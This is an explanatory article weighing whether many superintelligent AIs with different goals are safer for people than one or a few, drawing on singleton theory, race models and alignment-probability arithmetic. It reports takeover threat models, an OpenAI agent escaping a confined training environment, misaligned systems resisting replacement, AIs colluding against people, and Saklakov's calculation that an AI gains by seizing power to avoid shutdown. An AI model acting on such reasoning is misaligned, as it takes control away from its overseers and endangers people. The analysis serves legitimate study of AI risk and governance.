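# Many Superintelligent AIs with Different Goals: Safer or Riskier for People than One or a Few?

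## What the question is and where it came from

Companies and governments in several countries are working towards artificial intelligence that would be far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including strategy and research. People usually call such a system a *superintelligence*. If several builders succeed at around the same time, there will be several superintelligences, and they may have different goals. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance disagree about whether people would be better off in that world than in one where one system, or a few, held most of the power.

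Some years from now, there might be a dozen superintelligent AIs, some built by a few American companies, others by a few Chinese companies, and one by a military laboratory. Together they would run factories, write software, advise ministries and design their own successors. Each builder would have trained its system to be useful and harmless, tested it, and liked the results. But nobody would have verified what any of the twelve would do outside a test, once it no longer had to answer to anyone. Some might care about people, while others might care about something that only resembled caring about people during training. The question is whether people would be safer with one such system, two, or a thousand.

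### Number, difference, power and direction

Debates about "many AIs" tend to mix four questions. The first is how many systems there are. The second is how much their final goals differ, or their *goal diversity*, which has no fixed connection with the number of systems. The third is how power is spread among them, because eleven weak systems do not restrain a twelfth that can overrule them all. The fourth is who directs the systems, if anyone does, since twelve systems that obey one president give that president the power of all twelve.

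In a paper on whether AI developers should share their work, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) distinguished the fear that a small group might capture the future from the fear that the world might come under one coordinated decision-making body. A person can fear the first and still want the coordinated body, since a great many people might steer it together. Who directs AI systems is still unsettled. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, there is no predictable balance between American AI firms and the state, as the falling-out between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 showed.

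Setting the number of systems against the difference in their goals gives four cases.

| | Similar goals | Different goals |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Two or three systems that want the same outcome. In effect one agent, and people depend on that outcome being good for them. | Two or three rivals, say one American and one Chinese. Each can block the others, or strike a deal that leaves people out. |
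| Many systems | A million copies of one model. A huge workforce with one set of aims, which may count as one agent. | Thousands of systems from many builders, each after something else. None can plan for the whole. |

The million copies are the case most likely to mislead, because their number doesn't protect people if they all want the same outcome. Suppose the model has a hidden preference for a world run by models like itself, and one copy sees a chance to bring that about. The other 999,999 have no reason to stop it. But if each copy wants resources for itself, the copies are rivals despite their identical code, much as two buyers with identical tastes will bid against each other for one house. Even rival copies may fail together. Bostrom pointed out that AIs built from one template might all contain the same flaw in their controls, and that sharing code between laboratories makes this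 more likely.

Kaj Sotala, a researcher who blogs as xuenay (2016), asked how anyone would tell several cooperating AIs from one AI made of many parts. If the systems share information so fully that several can work on the same data at once, the difference is probably one of degree. The difference is clearer when each system has developed its own concepts and has to translate what it receives from the others. Sotala also noted that the members of such a group need not be individually superintelligent, since they might coordinate better than any human organisation can. A rough test is often enough for judging people's safety: if none of the systems would act to stop another from harming people, having several of them gives no protection.

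### Why the aims of a superintelligence matter so much

An *aligned* system is one whose aims include human welfare in a way people would endorse. Bostrom divided the difficulty of getting a good outcome into two problems. The control problem is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people AI empowers to use it for the common good. Spreading AI widely might help with the political problem while leaving the control problem unchanged or making it worse.

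Most writing on AI risk starts from the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A very intelligent system would not necessarily work out what is good and do it, and might instead be brilliant at pursuing an aim that people find pointless or horrible. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on a widely read blog, makes the argument with an analogy. Suppose aliens landed, explained that they had created humanity, and said that people were meant to have an urge to eat their children but lacked it by mistake. People would not want the mistake corrected. Similarly, a clever AI might well realise that its makers never meant it to have the drive it has, and still have that drive. The claim is only that an intelligent system can have bad aims, and how often training produces them in practice is an empirical question.

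A related claim is that most goals make power useful. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any project, so systems with very different final aims may all seek them. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible. It may take apart human infrastructure, and even human bodies, to build more circuits. Faced with a second chess machine that might win, it may calculate that the best move is to smash its opponent. If several powerful systems exist, each is therefore a possible obstacle to the others, and people are a possible obstacle to all of them. The claim does not cover every goal, since a system that aimed only to finish one game and then switch itself off would have little use for more power.

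### Singletons and multipolar outcomes

Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary. In a mailing-list post, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) said he did not yet have a really good definition of a "singleton", but insisted that the word did not imply a single mind. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short paper published in a philosophy journal in 2006, defined it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

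A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify as a singleton. So would a world dictatorship, or a democratic world republic whose citizens lived quite separate lives. Bostrom even allowed for a singleton with no government, in which everyone came to hold the same basic values, or a moral code spread because its followers favoured one another. All these arrangements could solve global coordination problems. A singleton could end arms races and stop competition from pushing the evolution of intelligent life in a dreadful direction. The drawback is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many ruins itself, people can emigrate, neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. A bad singleton would lack these remedies because it would have no neighbours. Bostrom nonetheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent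 life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, citing the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies.

The alternative is a *multipolar* outcome, in which several agents with different goals each hold enough power that none can overrule the rest. Bostrom gave such outcomes a chapter in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought these arguments to a wide public. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 17*, the chapter defines them more loosely, as outcomes in which no single agent takes over the world. Such a world might arise on its own, or someone might arrange it for safety. Forecasting it requires knowing how the agents will treat each other as well as what each of them wants. The same summary warns that the book's short treatment of the subject did not reflect a consensus, and names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps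 the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

Under these definitions, the number of AI systems doesn't settle whether a world is a singleton or multipolar. According to the EA Forum's entry on "singleton", humanity would only have to behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as one. A thousand AI systems under a treaty that none of them could break might therefore be a singleton, while two superpowers with one system each would be a multipolar world. Two people can therefore disagree about how many systems there should be while wanting much the same world.

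Hibbard described the choice as a dilemma in a book that first went online in 2014. He argued that interactions among several superintelligent systems will be so hard to predict that nobody can be confident they will help people rather than harm them, while a single system will have absolute power over humanity and tempt whoever controls it to abuse that power. He saw one way out, which was for the systems to find competition too dangerous for the people they serve and negotiate a common set of values. He also doubted that anyone could make competing corporations and nations accept a single system, and he expected builders close to success to cut corners on ethics. He called his instincts somewhat libertarian, but the design he proposed was "collectivist and intrusive", partly because he feared what competing private systems would do.

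### OpenAI's founding argument

The best-known early case for many AIs came from the founders of OpenAI. In May 2015 the investor Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. That December OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges. In its founders' view, AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". That wording is from OpenAI's own page. The copy of the press release that Conn (2015) posted that day in *OpenAI Announced* had a more cautious ending, "as is possible safely", which MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quoted.

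In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted by Slate Star Codex, Musk described the choice as "do you want many AIs, or a small number of AIs?" He thought many was probably good. Levy asked whether open AI would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He said that if a single AI were a billion times more powerful than anything else and it went wrong, nothing could counteract it.

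The essay's main complaint was that both men spoke of people *using* a superintelligence, as if it were an ordinary appliance. It imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing. If Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral downloads it and switches it on first. The essay argued that wide distribution made sense only if AI improved slowly and proved easy to control. It warned of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI as smart as a cow in January has proved the Riemann hypothesis by February. AI has instead improved over years, through successive models from several companies, so on speed, at least, events so far look more like the world OpenAI's founders had in mind. The complaint about control still applies, because Altman's analogy needs most AIs to be good, as most humans are, and nobody has verified that about the dozen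 systems.

OpenAI's founders read the essay. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, conceded in an email to the others that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should share in the benefits.

Bostrom later gave a version of the argument based on goals. In it, different developers would give their AIs different goals, no AI could seize control alone or in a coalition, and the AIs would compete for human customers by offering good terms, as corporations do. Bostrom doubted the comparison with corporations, which compete peacefully because a stronger state enforces the law. Without such a state, people might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to attach themselves to a strong power and hope that it won.

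### The builders in late 2026, and four positions

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic with Claude, OpenAI with GPT, and Google with Gemini. Chinese developers, including the makers of Kimi, release the best downloadable models, which are some months behind the leaders. Amazon, Meta, the French company Mistral and Musk's Grok project also build models. No public model yet outperforms the best people at nearly all mental work, but there are enough developers at similar levels that a world with a dozen superintelligent systems is no longer hard to imagine, though developers train their models in broadly similar ways. Heads of laboratories now debate the question publicly, and Altman still favours spreading AI widely. Researchers inside the laboratories have taken it up too. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative*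 (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, opens with the claim that AI's central challenge is shifting "from capability to coexistence".

Answers to this question fall into four groups. Some people think many systems with different goals are safer because the systems would keep each other in check and no single failure would be decisive. Others prefer one system or a few, because a developer with a secure lead has time to be careful and fewer systems means fewer chances for one to go badly wrong. A third group thinks the number makes no difference, because superintelligences would make a deal with one another that leaves people out, and act as one. A fourth thinks people's safety depends on the rules between the systems and the means to enforce them, and much less on the number of systems.

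## The case that many differing systems are safer

The best-known advocate of many AIs is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In late October, on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, he told John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that he would "intuitively" rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than a single enormously intelligent AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised the reasoning: society has plenty of flaws but is remarkably robust, because many people keep each other in check and work together. Altman had worried that AI was heading towards one centralised mind, and now sees more promise in teams of agents that check and compete with each other. Parekh, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees, and wrote in 2024 that in such a world one AI would be as unlikely to take over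 as one human is today.

Ramez Naam (2026), a computer scientist and novelist born in Egypt under a dictatorship, starts from politics in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*. He contrasts a "Singleton" future, where safety depends on the flawless design of one AI, with a "Plural" one, where almost everyone has access to powerful AIs and safety comes from decentralisation and checks and balances. He expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world, and calls it messy and imperfect in the way democracy is.

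The science fiction writer David Brin (2026) went furthest in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, calling competition among AIs, under well-defined incentives, "the only conceivable route to anything like a soft landing". He thinks modern societies used this kind of competition to partly curb how people prey on one another, and that AIs without such incentives will evolve through predation, as animals did. He complains that nobody is breeding AI "dogs" to hold off the predatory AI "wolves".

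Altman, Naam and Brin don't want quite the same world. Altman wants a vast number of AIs that are only a little smarter than people. Naam mostly wants people to have access to AI, and Brin wants rivalry under rules. Five arguments support their preferences and those of the philosophers who take the same side: that among many systems, some will be aligned; that the systems will restrain each other; that people can find allies among them; that later systems can correct earlier mistakes; and that nobody will be able to own or rule everything. If one of these arguments fails, the others could still hold.

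### One draw or many

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein gave the clearest version of the argument from numbers in a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect. They imagined that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. If a large number survive instead, about 10 per cent of them will be aligned. They preferred the second outcome because people would have advocates among the surviving systems. They thought humanity could survive even if each system was unlikely to be aligned, so long as a "critical mass" of them was. They called their judgement tentative and did not say how large the critical mass would have to be.

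If each of 50 systems independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the probability that all of them are misaligned is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent. The chance of at least one aligned system is therefore about 99.5 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for a dozen systems. But one aligned system among 50 may be able to do very little, and the aligned share does not grow with the number of systems. It settles near 10 per cent. Among 1,000 systems, it will lie between 8 and 12 per cent about 95 times in 100. Adding systems therefore makes an aligned majority almost impossible.

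Suppose all the systems are equally powerful, and people are safe if and only if the aligned systems reach the critical mass. The chance that people are safe is then the chance that enough of the systems are aligned.

| Number of systems | Critical mass 5% | Critical mass 20% | Critical mass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 12 | 72% | 11% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 89% | 2.5% | near 0 |
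| 1,000 | over 99.9% | near 0 | near 0 |

With a single system, people have a 10 per cent chance of being safe in every column, because that system holds all the power and is either aligned or not. If the critical mass is 5 per cent, 50 systems need three aligned members, which they will usually have, and people are nearly nine times as likely to be safe as with one system. If the critical mass is 20 per cent, 50 systems need ten aligned members but have only five on average, and people are four times as likely to be safe with one system. In large populations, many systems are safer than one if the critical mass is below 10 per cent, and less safe if it is above.

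Small populations are an exception. One aligned system among five makes up a fifth of the total, so five systems do four times as well as one even at a critical mass of 20 per cent. With a dozen systems, the advantage is almost gone.

Nobody knows what the critical mass is. It could be low if aligned systems can easily defend people, or if the misaligned ones are mostly occupied with other things. It could also be 100 per cent, if one bad system could kill everyone before the rest reacted. In that case, people would be far safer with one system than with twelve, because twelve systems that each had a 90 per cent chance of being aligned would all be aligned only 28 per cent of the time. Naam in effect conceded this in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam 2026), an interview from November. Asked what evidence would change his mind, he said it would be believing that "an AI model by itself could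 pose a material extinction risk". So he disagrees with people who fear superintelligence mostly about how dangerous one system is, and much less about what would follow if it were that dangerous.

War between the systems is a separate danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warned that humanity might end up as a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between AIs, and accepted that if such conflict were likely enough, the one-time gamble on a single system might be safer. With 10 per cent odds of alignment and a critical mass of 5 per cent, 50 systems are safer than one unless the chance of a war that destroys humanity exceeds 88 per cent. If developers get better at alignment, so that each system has a 60 per cent chance, and the critical mass is half, a hundred systems reach it 98 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for a single system. But they lose that advantage once the risk of a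 ruinous war passes 39 per cent. If each system is 90 per cent likely to be aligned, a war risk of 10 per cent is enough to cancel the advantage. So the argument from numbers is most persuasive to someone who is pessimistic about alignment but fairly relaxed about both the critical mass and war, which is a possible but unusual combination of views.

The table also overstates the safety of having many systems, in two ways. It treats the draws as independent, though developers who train their systems in similar ways may succeed or fail together. It also gives every system equal power. If one of a dozen systems held 60 per cent of the total power and the critical mass were half, people's safety would depend on a single draw, regardless of the other eleven systems' goals.

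Under these assumptions, the average aligned share is 10 per cent whether there is one system or a thousand. Having many systems replaces a small chance of aligned AI holding all the power with a near certainty of it holding about a tenth. Anyone who thinks a tenth of the power would give people most of what they need should prefer many systems. The table can't represent that view because it uses an all-or-nothing threshold.

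### Rivals and allies

Systems might also restrain each other even if none of them is aligned, because each wants to stop the others from getting too strong. Naam would like the whole AI community to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". He also thinks wide access is the best way to let people secure their own websites and networks. Altman's comments to Collison lend this some support. He said AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, that people had missed for about 20 years, and he expects many more to turn up as people point the models at old code. He also thinks the models make it practical to rebuild software with safer designs, which would have seemed insane two years earlier. Attackers can use models too, so wide access helps only if defenders find and fix the holes first.

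Wu's (2022) student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, compared one AI with many in the worst case, the best case and a middle case. Wu preferred many in all three, but some of the reasons are better than others.

In Wu's worst case, AIs rule the earth, enslave people while they are useful, then neglect them, and remove any who get in the way. Wu thought total extermination was far less likely with several AIs, because one of them might calculate that killing everyone would help its rivals more than itself, and intervene. Wu quoted a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and the fisherman profits. But rivalry between AIs protects people only if killing them would change the balance between the AIs. If people are equally in every AI's way, no rival has a reason to defend them, and having more AIs means there are more that might start killing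 people.

Wu's comparison is most persuasive in the best case, where all the AIs mean well. A well-meaning system can still misunderstand what people want. If told to make them happy, it might drug them, as the rulers do in *Brave New World*. If that system holds all the power, nobody can correct the mistake. If it is one of several, the others can stop it, and because they mean well, they have every reason to. Wu added that AIs and humans should agree in advance on rules limiting each system's power, and that the other AIs should punish or even eliminate any system that breaks them. Much of the safety here therefore comes from those rules, not only from the number of systems.

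In the middle case, a single AI gives human interests some weight among its other goals, while a world of many AIs contains some that serve people and some that work against them. People would side with the friendly ones and try to win over the rest. Wu admitted that this might end in misery, but argued that "it is better to have a choice than no choice". That may be a good reason to value human agency, but it does not show that people would be safer. A single AI that controlled everything, had no rival to fight and cared even a little about people might look after them very well.

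Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also thought that people could be useful allies. Small states often gain influence by forming coalitions with larger ones, and humanity might do the same with superintelligences, even if most of them were misaligned. Wu likewise pointed out that an ally need not be aligned, as long as it had its own reasons for supporting people.

Small states have influence because they have something to offer. Iceland had no army but became a founding member of NATO because it sits in the middle of the North Atlantic. For a while, people will have plenty to offer AI systems too. They own the data centres and power stations, can grant or refuse legal rights, and do the physical work that keeps computers running. A system competing with near equals might offer a lot in return for any of these. But an AI would want to be able to do each of these things for itself, and several companies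 are already trying to automate the physical work. If people made an alliance early, while they still had something to offer, it would need terms that a stronger partner would keep later. Nobody has worked out how to write such terms, although states face a milder version of the problem whenever they sign a treaty with a rising power.

### Second chances

If one system will control everything, its makers have to align it correctly on the first try, before they have seen anything quite like it. People rarely get difficult engineering right that way. When many systems have similar power, the first bad one does not decide the future. People can study it, replace it, and build the next one knowing what went wrong.

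The history of language models supports this. Hardly anyone working on AI safety predicted them, and most of the earlier theoretical work did not obviously apply to them. Researchers in 2015 would probably not have known where to begin if they had to design, on paper, a way to make a modern chatbot behave. Developers found methods that work fairly well by trying them on one model after another. Having many systems of similar strength would also make speed less important, because a company that finished a few months late would lose only some market share.

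The argument that many systems would give people second chances is good, and perhaps the best of the five, but it depends less on the number of systems than it seems to. One careful developer could also learn from a series of models, as long as each was too weak to resist being replaced. Second chances end once any system becomes too powerful to remove, and having many systems delays this only while none pulls far ahead of the others.

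New systems also have to replace old ones. In a simple example, three generations are equal in size, and 10, 30 and 60 per cent of their systems, respectively, are aligned. The final aligned share is 60 per cent if each generation replaces the last, but 33 per cent if the old systems keep running with equal power. A misaligned system has an obvious reason to keep running, and to influence its successor's design if people let it help.

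Finally, people must notice a mistake before they can correct it. By Parekh's account, Altman told Collison that confining powerful models works up to a point and that monitoring them, including their internal activity, works further, but that in the end people need real confidence that the models want humans to stay in control. A recent case at OpenAI shows correction working. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September after one of its AI agents broke out of a confined training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A developer without competitors would not have lost ground by pausing, so the rivalry that leaves room for a second attempt also makes it harder to stop after the first.

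### No single owner

Naam's main fear is tyranny. He blames some of the worst catastrophes of the last century on too much power in the hands of one person, government or group. He says more than a hundred years of history support this fear, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. So he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI is too dangerous for a world where power is spread among many.

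*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post connected with the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on decentralised AI, lists ways that central control could go wrong. One group's values could become permanently entrenched, and vicious competition for the top position tends to favour ruthless people. A single centre is also a target for theft and extortion, and it has fewer outsiders looking for flaws in its systems, so a deceptive AI could fool it more easily. Even if a single dominant system would have been benign, the attempt to build it could start a war, because a nuclear power might attack first if it believed that a rival's AI project was about to win everything.

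The history is less one-sided than Naam suggests. Stalin, Hitler and Mao all ruled in a world of many competing states, but that competition did not save the people living under their regimes. Other states limited how far such regimes could spread, and ended Hitler's in a war that killed tens of millions of people. A world with twelve superintelligences could likewise contain twelve tyrannies, each secure at home. Naam's plural societies are also mostly countries with one government, one system of courts and one army, and that common authority is roughly what many AIs of equal strength would lack.

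There is little historical evidence about the alternative either, since no single power has ever ruled the whole world. Both futures would be new, so it is hard to say which side bears the burden of proof. Rod Deyo, a reader who commented on Naam's essay, thought there would probably be many models but saw no reason to expect anything particularly good from that. He asked readers to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

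Avoiding tyranny would also take more diversity among AIs than the industry now offers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds will decide almost everything. Ten is better than one if the worry is a lone dictator, but it is still a very small group to hold the power that billions of people now share, however unequally. Altman's trillion AIs would not spread that power more widely if most of them were copies of the same few models.

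### Why checks work between people

All these writers base their arguments on human society, where people can restrain each other partly because they are similar in strength. Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that the weakest man can kill the strongest, by a trick or by joining with others. Someone who wants much more power than one person can have must recruit followers, which takes time, and other people can see it happening. An AI can copy itself instead. Its copies can share what they learn and operate as many machines as they have computing power for. It might also improve its own software on computers it already has, which outsiders would find hard to detect. Rivals can still contain a growing system by joining forces against it, if they notice in time and no system is too far ahead.

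Death also limits how long a person can hold power. Stalin's successors began releasing prisoners within weeks of his death in 1953. An AI system does not age, and the nearest equivalent is its replacement by a new model. This currently happens roughly every few months, because companies want to sell better models. Replacement works as a check only while somebody other than the old model makes the decision.

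The largest difference is in mutual dependence. *Liberty by Design*, a book-length essay on AI and political power, points out that companies, governments and armies all need human workers. It describes this as an implicit check on leaders, because an institution fails if its people leave. A general who orders a coup needs soldiers willing to carry it out, but could do without them if the armed forces were fully automated. Superintelligent systems might still depend on each other, for example if one ran the chip factories and another the electricity grid, but it is much less clear that they would still depend on people.

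Checks between AI systems might carry over from human society reasonably well, but the protection that people get from them carries over badly. In a democracy, the voters, judges and journalists who restrain the powerful are among the people who benefit. Superintelligences that restrained one another would be protecting themselves. For much of the nineteenth century, a rough balance among the European powers helped keep the peace in Europe, but it did not protect people outside it. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, where no African state had a seat, those powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa.

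Altman's wording partly helps here. AIs that are only *slightly* superhuman would probably still need other agents, including people, so they would be fairly comparable to members of a human society. But something would have to keep them that way, since any developer could gain by building a much cleverer one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. As Constantin noted, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Until those questions are answered, a world of a trillion modest AIs is an appealing goal without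 a way to reach it. If they were answered, the safety of that world would still depend largely on common rules.

### Who is making the argument

Altman has a commercial interest here. OpenAI sells access to AI models, and a trillion of them would be a very large market. According to ThePrint, OpenAI has filed preliminary papers to go public, and one of its three main goals is to give everyone on earth a personal artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can match or surpass people. In their November post, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". That may well be true, but a company hoping to keep selling powerful AI to as many people as possible would also want governments to believe it.

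Altman's interest in this argument is a reason to examine his assumptions more closely, particularly that most AIs will turn out well and that developers will catch the bad ones. But it does not make the argument wrong, and the calculations about critical mass give the same result whoever does them. Altman said much the same in 2015, when OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell, although even then he wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first. Neither Naam nor Brin runs an AI laboratory, though Brin has a book about AI to promote.

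Commercial interest could also support the opposite conclusion, that one system is safer than many. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told employees in October 2026 about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI systems run on. A laboratory that expected to be that firm would have a strong business reason to argue that a single system is safer.

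## The case that one or few systems are safer

People who want fewer superintelligences can accept much of what Altman and Naam say about checks and balances. But they worry that checks work badly against a danger that only has to get through once. They also expect rival builders to skimp on safety, and rival systems to fight wars in which people are bystanders. Some also hope that a single well-made system would end the races between builders and keep the peace.

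### One failure is enough

Suppose each system independently has a 2 per cent chance of being both willing and able to destroy humanity. With 20 systems, humanity survives only if all 20 are harmless, which has a probability of 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 per cent. The risk is therefore about 33 per cent. It would be about 6 per cent with three systems and 87 per cent with a hundred. For 20 systems to be as safe as one system with a 2 per cent chance, each would need a chance of about 0.1 per cent.

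This is a weakest-link calculation, in which everyone's safety depends on the worst system. It assumes a critical mass of 100 per cent, meaning that every system must be safe because a single attacker can succeed against all the others. That is plausible for an engineered pandemic, which might infect most people before the 19 well-meaning systems noticed it. It is much less plausible for conquest, which requires territory, factories and months of fighting, and so gives the other systems time to combine against the attacker.

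The result changes if the other systems can defend people. Suppose each system has a 2 per cent chance of attacking, and the others stop nine attacks in ten. Each system then has a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and the 20 together have about a 4 per cent chance. That is far lower than the 33 per cent without any defence, but still twice the risk from a lone system that nobody could stop. To match the lone system's risk, the others would have to stop about 19 attacks in 20. As a rule of thumb, N systems are as safe as one if they stop all but one in N attacks, so the defence has to improve as the number of systems grows. Whether it can improve enough depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending.

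Like the table of critical masses, the calculation treats the chances as independent. If the systems were instead either all harmless or all dangerous, the risk would be about 2 per cent, but if they were all dangerous, there would be no friendly system to defend anyone.

The same arithmetic applies to careful builders who make honest mistakes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). Suppose a design is unsafe, and each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that somebody releases it is 10 per cent with one developer and 41 per cent with five. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries,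 several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

### How a race wears down safety

So far each system's 2 per cent has stayed the same however many rivals its builder had, but competition could push it up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how this might happen.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, but when µ is small, a mediocre team can win by dropping its precautions.

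Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. A team with zero enmity doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own skill or its rivals'. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it now runs an extra risk of d. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

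With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the risk is 80 per cent. If every team knows every other team's skill, the risk rises to 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. In that case, the leading team bases its safety level on its lead over the runner-up, which is usually smaller when there are more teams.

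| Number of teams | Skills unknown, enmity 1 | Skills known to all, enmity 1 | Skills unknown, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| 12 | 92% | 92% | 83% |

When skills are unknown, the number of teams and their enmity affect the risk only through their product, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 run the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. More teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five.

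The model supports having one builder more strongly than having a few. In the first column, going from five teams to two lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, and going from two to one removes the remaining 50, because a team without rivals has no reason to cut back on safety. In the weakest-link calculation, by contrast, going from 20 systems to three removes most of the danger.

However, the lone team's perfect record comes from the model's assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up speed. A real developer with no rivals might be careless, rush to make money, or take every known precaution and still fail. The model also ends with the first AI, so its developers cannot learn from a series of weaker ones, as real developers have.

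Rendall and colleagues think a race between the United States and China would take time and money away from alignment research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. The three call the result, if several powers gamble this way at once, "global Russian roulette".

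Rendall and colleagues do not conclude that one country should hurry to build superintelligence first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to slow down and get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan depends on China not attacking to prevent this, and then either accepting American terms or losing a war that does tolerable damage. They also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence now, though it might start if it believed the United States was.

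So anyone who wants a single system needs a way to get one without a race. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge. Others have proposed an international monopoly on advanced AI research, similar to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union did not accept that plan, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI version to face some of the same obstacles.

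### Reasons to strike first

Builders create the dangers of a race, but the systems themselves might also have reasons to attack. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) worked out when an AI that cared only about its own task would do better by seizing power than by cooperating.

In Saklakov's example, the AI earns one unit of reward per step for as long as it runs, and values each future step 1 per cent less than the one before. People have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down at each step. Cooperation is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25 units. Seizing power permanently ends the threat of shutdown and is worth 99 units, minus whatever reward the AI loses in the takeover. The AI therefore gains by attacking if it would lose less than about 48.75 units, nearly as much as it could expect from cooperating.

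Saklakov then added people who understand the AI's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by attacking, these people do best to shut it down first. The AI expects this, so no peaceful equilibrium exists. Saklakov conjectured that among several AIs, a single one that would lose nothing by attacking could start a conflict that draws in the rest. Peace would then require every advanced AI to be worse off if it attacked. Saklakov left the mathematics of several AIs to later work.

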